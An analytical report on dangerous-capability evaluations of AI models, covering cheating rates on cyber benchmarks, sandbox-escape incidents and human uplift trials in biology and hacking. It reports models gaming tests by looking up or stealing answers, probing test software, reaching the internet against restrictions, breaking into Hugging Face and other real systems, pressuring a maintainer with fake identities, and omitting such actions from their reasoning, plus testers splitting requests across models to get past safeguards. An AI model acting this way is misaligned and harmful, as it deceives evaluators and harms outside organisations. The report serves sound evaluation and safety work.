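Other reviews of test logs give very different rates of cheating. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its past logs, and people checked every successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the findings, report that models used online lookup to solve tasks in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a public set of 40 CTF tasks from past competitions. The four cases were three by OpenAI's GPT-5 and one by its o3. CAISI calls the figure a lower bound, and found that failed attempts to cheat were much more common. For instance, every model tried at least once to guess a flag, and none succeeded.

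*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rate of cheating. The researchers tested 22 models with web search tools on 23 of the Cybench tasks. With no rule against looking up solutions, 78 of the 210 successful runs (37.1%) involved cheating. The paper also cites an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, which found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs.

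*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating broadly to include searching for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the test software for the answer. All five models in the study tried at least one of these. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

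In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) traced the source of the 1,056 flags that six leading models recovered on 240 tasks from four benchmarks. Only 17 came from memory or an outside source.

| Review | What the reviewers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench tasks solved through online lookup | 0.3% of all runs |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags recalled from memory or looked up | 1.6% of recovered flags |
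| Stein and colleagues | Cybench tasks solved by finding write-ups or overwriting tests | 3.4% of successful runs |
| AISI | Attempts at any kind of cheating, successful or not | 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, depending on the model |
| Kouremetis and colleagues | Successful Cybench runs with any sign of cheating | 37.1% of successful runs |

The rates differ partly because they have different denominators. The 78 cheated passes that Kouremetis and colleagues found are 15% of all their runs without a rule, which is still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

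Much of the remaining difference probably comes from what the reviewers counted as cheating. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. A search may return links that reveal only the benchmark's name, pages that reveal some of the question's context, or pages that contain both the question and its answer. Kouremetis and colleagues could mark a run as cheated if the agent searched for the competition's name, even if it found nothing useful. CAISI counted a run as cheating only if the agent solved the task because of what it found, and Milner and colleagues looked at where the flag first appeared.

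The models and tools differed too. In CAISI's logs, only two of the more recent and capable models succeeded, and they had to reach the web through general programming tools. Kouremetis and colleagues tested mostly newer models and gave them search tools. They also suggest that other evaluators' standing instructions may already discourage cheating. That does not explain the gap with CAISI, whose Cybench instructions had not told models that they couldn't look up flags or walkthroughs, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*.

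AISI's cheating rates include failed attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating inflates scores. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

Taking tests offline would not remove every shortcut. Milner and colleagues found that the model came across 151 flags in the task's own files or environment without carrying out an attack, nearly nine times the number that came from memory or lookup. CAISI had a similar problem when it accidentally left a Cybench solution in a configuration file.

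### Copied answers in an inability argument

Copying inflates scores less than these rates suggest, because many models that copy could have solved the task without copying. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated their test with an instruction to solve each task legitimately and not to search for the flag or solution. One model's run under this instruction was invalid. The other 21 models passed 205 tasks without the instruction and 204 with it. Their cheated passes fell from 75 to 30, while their clean passes rose from 130 to 174.

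A sterner version warned that monitors would fail any model caught cheating. It cut cheated passes to 11 across all 22 models, and total passes fell from 210 to 185. Some of the original score therefore depended on copying, but the drop of 25 was well under half of the 78 cheated passes.

Claude Opus 4.8 changed the most. Without any instruction, it passed 19 of the 23 tasks but cheated on 11 of those 19. With the milder instruction, it passed 20 and showed no sign of cheating. Each model tried each task only once per condition, but Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance would typically move a model's result by about four tasks, far less than Claude Opus 4.8's rise from eight clean passes to 20.

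CAISI suggests that where models often break the rules, an AI judge could automatically mark those runs as failures. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, but in a safety case it makes a run with an unknown outcome look like evidence that the model can't do the task. Under that rule, Opus 4.8 would have scored 8 out of 23 in the first condition, although it could solve at least 20. An evaluator who finds cheating should rerun the task without access to the solution or, to be cautious, count the run as a pass.

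Solution contamination raises scores, so it is unlikely to make a dangerous model look safe. Failure with the whole web available, solutions included, is better evidence of inability than failure offline. If the model passes, though, the evaluator has to find out whether it solved the task or copied the answer. Contamination is still a fairly weak reason to go offline when the evaluator is trying to show that a model lacks a capability, and the risk to real systems is a much stronger reason.

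### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test on the ExploitGym benchmark. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their full ability. The test environment was supposed to be offline except for an internal service that let the models install software packages.

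The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, reached the internet even though the evaluator had restricted their access. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took test solutions from its production database. OpenAI believes the models were narrowly focused on solving the benchmark. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own systems. Both reasons for restricting access apply here, since the models attacked a real company to copy answers.

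AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately left internet access open. In 10 runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, so the figures are a poor guide to how often models take such actions.

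AISI had allowed internet access because the agents needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. Closed-book tests are doubtful because they don't reproduce those conditions. AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. In its account of the tests, OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents knew which networks they could attack but had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet.

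AISI has since begun requiring staff to justify internet access for an evaluation instead of allowing it by default. The institute is building finer network controls into its simulated networks; its other tests already had them. It is also adding monitoring that can block an action during a run, and more checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

Those checks may matter a good deal, because several of the worst cases involved broken tasks. In some of the 122 runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible to the agent unless it went outside the rules. In one of the starkest cases in AISI's cheating study, a configuration error had also made the task impossible, and a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems. Milner and colleagues describe a milder case, in which Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its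 target and took the flag from the competition organisers' public repository. But some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Evaluators also need to verify that an offline test has no internet access. OpenAI reports that Irregular, a security company that tests its models, told the models they had no internet access when a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and a model attacked the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

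### What each remedy restores and loses

Evaluators can give a model some of an attacker's references without giving it unrestricted internet access. The options differ in how many of those references they restore, and most address only one of the two problems.

| Remedy | What the model can use | What the test loses | Protection for real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline copies of references | Manuals, papers and packages that the evaluator selects | The search itself, and any source the evaluator did not think of | Good, if the isolation holds |
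| Approved domains | Selected live websites | Sources that are not on the list | Partial |
| Fresh tasks | The whole web | Repeated runs and easy comparison with older scores | None |
| Stated rules | The whole web except for solutions | Certainty that the model complied | Only if the model obeys |
| Transcript review | The whole web | Staff time, and runs that the evaluator has to repeat | None, unless reviewers watch live |

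Offline copies work well when the evaluator can predict what an attacker would read. Shao and colleagues' library of CTF write-ups is a good example, and it left out write-ups from the competition that the test tasks came from. But if a model needs a manual that the evaluator didn't include, it will look less capable than it is. The evaluator also has to check the copies for solutions, since one of the agent's cheats in *CTFusion* came from an ordinary software package.

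A list of approved domains lets the model choose among live sources. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) recommends limiting each task to the hosts it needs and disabling the internet for tasks that need none. Large sites are a problem for such lists. GitHub, for instance, hosts documentation and useful code but also CTF solutions, and the agent in *CTFusion* copied some of its flags from there.

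*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much restrictions reduce agents' performance. It tested 12 coding agents on 89 ordinary computing tasks, first in an open environment and then under a strict policy that combined a list of 205 approved domains with a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points under the strict policy. Seven tasks became impossible, one of them because of the domain list alone.

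An intermediate condition gives a rough idea of the list's effect, which the experiment does not isolate. On the 82 tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 66.9% when the agents lost only their administrator rights, and to 65.1% when the researchers added the domain list and the other restrictions. So a long list of approved sites may reduce coding agents' success only slightly on average, although hacking may depend more on obscure sources. The agents also ran out of time more often under the strict policy, in 16.4% of runs compared with 12.0%. Evaluators who restrict access should therefore allow more time, so that they don't mistake a slow workaround for inability.

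Fresh tasks solve the copying problem most completely, because the model can search the whole web without finding the solution. Lee and colleagues recommend live competitions for this reason. But a competition lasts only a few days, and they could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Each competition also has different tasks, which makes scores hard to compare over time. An evaluator can also write tasks and keep them private, as with the answers to the Virology Capabilities Test. Neither approach stops an agent from attacking a real website.

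Rules take almost no effort to add, and the results from Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that most models largely follow them. But even under the sternest warning, eight of the 22 models passed at least one task by cheating. Seven models that had not previously searched the test machinery for flags began to do so. Evaluators who forbid searching for solutions also still need to tell the agent which outside systems it must leave alone.

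Transcript review gives the evaluator the most freedom but is laborious. Milner and colleagues tried a simple keyword check on the command that first produced each flag. It marked as suspicious 28.2% of the flags that models had earned through an attack and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it could not distinguish the two. Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge missed signs of cheating in logs of more than 100 messages. They added an automated pattern search and human review.

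Evaluators can't reliably detect cheating by asking the model. In AISI's study, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) recommends hiding random values, known as canaries, where an honest solver has no reason to look. If an agent reproduces one, the evaluator knows not to trust its score. These checks can correct a result after the run, but they don't prevent the agent from attacking someone during it.

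CAISI runs coding evaluations fully offline, but in cyber evaluations it lets models install packages and visit approved domains. It based this policy on its logs, which showed that models used the internet mostly to install packages. In cyber tasks they also read documentation and "cheat sheets", and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a database that helps with some cryptography problems.

Internet access can reveal the answers to coding tests, which often require a model to fix an old bug in public software that later versions have already fixed. CAISI found o3 reading newer code on GitHub and installing newer versions through a package manager, so even package installation can reveal the answer. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what models try to access, and accepts that for some tasks full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure a model's upper limit. CAISI had to read other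 evaluators' published transcripts to learn that they ran the same coding benchmark offline.

CAISI's cyber policy is clearly better than a closed-book test for supporting an inability argument about hacking, because it gives the model the kind of documentation any novice could find. Its rules for CVE-Bench match real attacks less closely. CAISI now lets models download the target's source code, as human researchers do, but still forbids them to look up detailed analyses of the flaw or existing exploit code. The ban makes sense for testing whether a model can write the exploit itself. However, someone attacking an unpatched system would look for existing exploit code first, so a model's failure under this rule is weak evidence that it could not help an attacker.

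## Human trials with an internet-only control group

An evaluator who tests a model by itself has to decide which references to let it use. A trial with human participants largely avoids that decision. Researchers give two groups of people the same task and let both search the web, but only one group may also use AI models. Both groups can read the same papers, manuals and forum posts, so a difference in their results that is too large to be luck measures uplift from the models.

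Researchers have run trials of this kind with written questions, attack plans, simulated networks and real laboratory work. The models improved participants' results a great deal on written questions and much less in laboratory work.

### The first trials

The largest early trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 100 participants: 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone worked through five research tasks on the stages of creating a biological threat. Graders scored the answers for accuracy out of 10 without knowing which participants had GPT-4. GPT-4 raised the average score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

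The two gains are hard to compare because OpenAI gave only the experts a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. For security reasons, OpenAI also switched off the model's browsing and other tools, so GPT-4 was working closed-book even though its users could look things up. OpenAI thought tools could have made the model noticeably more useful.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a similar exercise the same year. Fifteen teams planned biological attacks, some using only the internet and others also using language models. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.64) and that the models dated from the summer of 2023.

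Anthropic's small trials in 2025 found more uplift than OpenAI's and RAND's had. According to Gupta and colleagues' summary, participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 as with the internet alone, and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues write that this kind of result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also note that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants. Better models may explain the greater uplift, but the tasks and scoring also differed, and with so few people luck could account for a good part of it.

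### Novices answering written questions

In February 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a much more thorough trial of written and computer-based work. It used eight sets of questions and tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, and two cohorts of novices. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical training and could program in Python, typically did one longer task each, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models could compare answers from several leading models of mid-2025 and use a research tool that searched the web and wrote reports.

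Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly that internet-only controls had, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% for the controls and just over 17% for novices with models, or about three and a half times as high.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
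| Coding task from a set of agentic biology tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% |

The researchers recorded participants' best guesses at regular intervals. The controls' scores stayed mostly flat as they spent more time on the web, while the scores of participants with models rose on most tests. The novices in the control group could not find whatever useful material was online, or did not know what to do with it. This counts against the assumption that a model adds little wherever the facts are already public.

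Novices with models also beat experts who used the internet on three of the four tests with an expert baseline. The exception was molecular biology, where the assisted novices scored only 25%.

The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On the molecular biology test, the models' average score alone was nearly twice that of the novices using them, and on LAB-Bench the models scored 61% alone while the novices using them scored 42%. Most participants tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some of this checking probably lowered scores. A model's score alone is therefore not a minimum for what a novice will achieve with it.

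On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, novices with models scored 27.8%, by contrast, while the best model alone scored 21.1%, perhaps because the novices had access to references. But a few participants found the exam's questions online, as they had with LAB-Bench. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early and asked people not to look at the LAB-Bench answers. Leaked answers probably did not cause the gap between the two groups of novices, since both had the web, but they could more easily have caused the gap between the novices and the models working alone.

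The long virology design task had a different flaw, because the researchers gave the novices the key paper, while the models tested alone had to find it. They also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for the human participants, so the scores of people and models on this task are not comparable. The more useful comparison is between the two groups of novices, who all had the key paper. Those without models did about as well as those with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise, which would mean that much of the models' usual value lay in finding the right source.

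Ten people is a small sample, and some participants had previously worked on testing language models, so other novices might gain less. Still, a gain this large on most of the tests is hard to dismiss.

### Attack plans and a hacking exercise

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon or the consultancy Nemesys Insights, gave 527 non-experts a task closer to an attacker's work. Participants wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks in invented scenarios. Except in the nuclear scenario, everyone had taken at least one relevant college course, but nobody had completed a relevant degree. One group had only a conventional search engine, another had an unreleased AI model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

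The researchers decided in advance that "material uplift" would mean a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the range of some measure, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The experts' ratings of the quality of the model's instruction were a poor guide to uplift.

| Field | Cases in which experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level | Material uplift |
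|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model taught chemistry about as well as it taught radiological topics, but only the radiological plans were materially better than plans made with a search engine. This may be partly because people could do more of the chemical task without a model. Evaluators who test only the model, closed-book or open-book, cannot measure how much people can do without it.

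The "No" entries do not show that any effect was small, because the rule was strict and corrected for testing many measures at once. Some of the revision group's improvement may have come from a second day of work, since nobody revised a plan without the model. Gupta and colleagues add that the developer trained the model against radiological misuse before wider release, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test.

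Researchers have also applied the design to hacking. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses, with 40 participants on a simulated network. The researchers paired participants with similar experience of such work, then randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and barred the other from using any language model. Experts rated the severity of 128 findings that the researchers had verified.

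The agent working alone never gained a foothold on any machine inside the network, and the researchers conclude that getting further in was difficult without a human. Although people often held the models back in the biology tests, human help seems to have been essential here. A developer who relied on the agent's failure when working alone would therefore have learned little about what a person could do with it.

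### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Each of the biology trials described above ended with a written document. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well novices could do hands-on lab work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and had no more than two weeks of experience in the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned them to use either the web alone or the web plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety classifiers off.

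The tasks followed the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus that is not known to cause disease. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive and growing, assemble pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and get cells to produce the virus. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked.

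Four of the 77 people with models completed the core workflow (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers calculate that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Most of the other results favoured the models, though not by much. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the controls, and the model group finished about six days sooner. People with models also got further through the tasks they did not finish. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the controls completed the step. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible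 interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after the fact because so few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

Even the top of that interval is well below Vaccaro and colleagues' example threshold of five. By that standard, the trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices dangerous help with laboratory work. If a developer had set the limit at a twofold gain, the same data would not have been enough to show that the models stayed below it.

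*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico that also found a small difference in the models' favour. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin, a job of about three days. Three of the five people with the web and ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with the web alone. After a second attempt, the reported totals were four of five and three of five, although the paper's account of the control group's attempts adds up to only two successes. With only five people in each group, one person's result could change the conclusion.

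### Why high scores did not carry over to the bench

The laboratory result surprised most forecasters. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict, before the result was known, how many participants would complete the core workflow. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

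| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The usual explanation is that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, as Aum Shinrikyo did with bacteria. The trial provides some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn skills such as keeping cells free of contamination better from a demonstration than from text. The controls could use YouTube too, so on this account they already had a resource that taught these skills better than the models did.

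Tacit knowledge does not explain the pattern across tasks very well. Cell culture was expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the controls managed it with only the web. DNA assembly begins with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a list, which anybody can do at a computer, yet far fewer people succeeded at it.

Many participants went wrong at that first step. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials, 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only the remaining 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) made the correct plasmids. The original analysis had made the low success rate look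 like a failure of hands-on skill because it counted 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials. Many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct.

Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to wrong advice from the models. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at lab work. Estimating uplift would also require the same breakdown for the controls. But the calculation suggests that better advice could have made a large difference without any improvement in manual skill.

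It also makes the trial a doubtful guide to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected only 7% of the model group to complete the workflow in a 2026 repeat, which now looks rather low. Trials like this have difficulty keeping up with new models. In an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors says that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and that four new leading models were launched while it was running.

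The tests also differ from laboratory work in who asks the questions. Experts write the questions in a test like the Virology Capabilities Test, using the correct terms and including the relevant details. A novice with a dish of dying cells has to work out what is relevant, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models did much worse with poor prompts. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a related problem with existing tests, which use charts and pictures chosen for scientific papers. These may be less ambiguous than what people see in everyday laboratory work.

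Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. METR points out that a trial's results depend on both the model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, so they may underestimate what more practised users could do. The evidence for this is mixed, since people who used the models more or uploaded more images were not detectably more successful at cell culture.

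A closed-book test therefore distorts a model's score in two opposite directions. It lowers the score by removing references that an attacker would have, and raises it by giving the model a clear question from someone who understands the subject, which a novice often cannot supply. The second effect was evidently larger for novices doing lab work in mid-2025. Models that outscored virologists from memory gave those novices little help, so anyone who had used the scores to forecast laboratory uplift would have greatly overestimated the danger.

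A developer cannot treat a low closed-book score as evidence of extra safety, because the laboratory trial used models with high scores and did not test whether a model that fails from memory would do better when given a paper. The developer can make a more limited argument, but only after testing the new model with references and with the clumsy questions novices ask. If its advice is no better than that of the mid-2025 models, it probably won't help novices in the laboratory much more than those models did.

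### Help that neither group could get

Hong and colleagues let participants in both groups read online forums, but not post on them. They also blocked email and messaging apps, and told participants not to study the subject outside their sessions. These rules were sensible because one helpful biologist could have skewed the comparison, but they meant that participants could look up documents and not ask other people for help.

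Contact with an expert could raise or lower the measured uplift. The model adds less if an expert can answer the questions a participant would otherwise ask it, but it may add more if it helps a novice understand and apply the expert's advice. The Los Alamos pilot gives a weak hint that expert contact lowers uplift. Staff offered brief expert help to anyone in either group who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that the task did not separate the two groups well because people without AI mostly managed it, and they warn that this help may partly explain why.

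A trial could settle the question by giving four groups the web and adding a model for one group, an expert on call for another, and both for a third. Until somebody runs it, the results from Cambridge apply best to a person working alone who has no one to ask or is afraid to ask. Blocking messages is realistic for that attacker, but much less so for a group with contacts like Aum's.

In other respects the participants had advantages that an attacker would not. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already there, and they did not have to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the conditions as intentionally very challenging, and a real attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks.

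A novice also does not have to do the bench work. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two trials from February 2026, describes an untested case in which a novice plans an experiment with AI and then has trained staff or an automated "cloud laboratory" carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then hardly matter, and the large gains that Zhang and colleagues found on written tasks would be the more relevant result. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this mainly on their team's combined bench experience of about 60 years, so it is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

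Researchers have tested how much models help experts only on written tasks. OpenAI's 2024 trial included 50 experts. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with models and 0.37 with the internet alone, although graders judged none of the plans fully viable. No published trial with a control group has measured how much models help trained scientists in a laboratory. Survey-type evidence suggests the gain may be smaller in the lab than on paper. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the lab.

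Trials with scientists are missing, and scientists matter most to current safety cases because the open question is now whether a model can stand in for rare experts. Most of the reasons the novices gained so little would not apply to scientists, who can ask precise questions, spot bad advice and carry out the procedure. METR recommends piloting such studies now, because expert teams are harder to recruit than students and success is harder to define when the research is new.

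## What developers and rule-makers say about test conditions

Developers publish much of the evidence for their safety decisions in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model. Readers have to start there to find out whether a model failed a test because it lacked the ability or because it lacked a search engine. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic says that the people who probed the model for help with weapons could generally let it search the web, and that one biology test gave it no internet access. Anthropic does not mention internet access for most of the other tests.

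The danger thresholds mostly concern what people could do with a model. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes developers as converging on a biological threshold defined by uplift to non-experts. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is of this kind. Most of the tests, however, measure the model working alone.

### The tests of Mythos 5.1

The table covers the chemical, biological and cyber tests that Anthropic used to judge how dangerous Mythos 5.1 is. For the exercises with people, Anthropic mostly used an earlier version of the model without safeguards.

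| Test | What the model had | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming, chemical and biological | Web search and research tools | None; experts rated the help they got | No rating at the level of a world-leading expert |
| Planning exercise on a crop disease | Web search and research tools | Specialists and generalists, all using the model | Specialists only slightly ahead |
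| Two long virology tasks | Works as an agent; search not specified | None given | 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 mark |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Not specified | Experts with the internet, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | Not specified | None given | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens |
| RNA design | Data, a graphics processor and Python libraries; internet not specified | 57 specialists; their resources not specified | Above the 75th percentile of the specialists |
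| Predicting whether a virus shell assembles | The same kind of computing tools, but no internet | None; compared with a protein model | Better than the protein model |
| ExploitBench | Vulnerable program and its fix | None given | 222 full exploits in 410 runs |
| OSS-Fuzz | An entry point for testing each program, no clues about flaws | None given | Top score on 17 of about 830 targets |
| Firefox 147 | Crashes that an earlier model had found | None given | 245 full exploits in 250 runs |
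| ExploitGym | Source code and an input that triggers the flaw | None given | More exploits than Mythos 5 |

None of the "not specified" entries in biology changes a verdict. Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the experts' score on the Virology Capabilities Test, and access to references would presumably only widen the gap. The model failed the screening test, but Anthropic treats it as having CB-1 capabilities anyway. Anthropic plans to retire that test because its automatic grader can reject valid designs and accept unworkable ones.

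Small changes in test software can shift a model's score by about as much as the difference between two models. Anthropic recently updated its version of the virology test to support newer models' thinking settings. After the update, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these shifts meaningful, and it is probably right. But a developer whose model scored three points below a threshold could not rely on that margin, even without considering how search access might affect the score.

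The cyber tests supply more material than the biology tests do. ExploitBench gives the agent the fix for each flaw, which an attacker would also have once a vendor publishes an update. OSS-Fuzz uses fully patched software and gives no hints, so it is closer to a search for unknown flaws. The Firefox test starts the agent from known crashes and leaves out the browser's outer layer of protection, so even 98% success does not mean the model can take over a real browser. Anthropic describes these materials carefully but doesn't say whether the agent could read manuals or search for similar exploits.

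Anthropic has reasons to be careful with internet access. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and broke into three organisations' real systems. But offline documentation would not carry the same risk.

One outside test did include a second AI model, a resource that attackers use and evaluators tend to forget. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. Its testers had to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws. They never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they succeeded by breaking the work into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model do the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided.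 That may be true, but testing this claim about uplift would require a run with the weaker model alone.

### Scores with and without tools

Developers could settle much of the argument about closed-book tests by publishing both closed-book and open-book scores for each dangerous task. The clearest pairs of scores in the Mythos 5.1 card come from tests of ordinary abilities rather than dangerous ones.

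| Test and model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography, Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% | 53.4 points |
| Chartography, Claude Fable 5 | 36.6% | 84.2% | 47.6 points |
| Chartography, Claude Fable 5.1 | 42.6% | 86.2% | 43.6 points |
| ArXivMath, Claude Mythos 5.1 | 91.33% | 93.88% | 2.55 points |

Chartography consists of 100 questions about specialised charts, such as survival curves and contour maps. The tools were an image cropper and a container holding the image file and standard software libraries. Neither gave the models reference material or answers from the web, yet the scores without them were badly misleading. With a danger threshold of 50%, all three models would have looked safe without tools and dangerous with them. The tools also removed most of the difference between models. Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points without tools and by about three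 with them.

This effect is much larger than the one Han and colleagues found with their science questions, where no model gained more than nine points. The tools may have suited one task better than the other, or newer models may be better at using them. Either way, an evaluator can't apply a correction from one test to another.

On ArXivMath, at the opposite extreme, tools added only five correct answers out of 196. Anthropic ran each of the 49 research-level problems four times, and the model already got nine in ten right without tools, so it had little room to improve. Anthropic adds that some of the June 2026 papers behind the problems may have been in the training data, which would raise scores both with and without tools.

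Anthropic also ran Humanity's Last Exam both closed-book and open-book, and plotted the results at different levels of effort. In the open-book version, the model could search the web, fetch pages and run code. Because the exam's questions are public, Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss it and had a second model read every transcript for signs of copied answers. Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong, a rule better suited to ranking models than to making a safety case.

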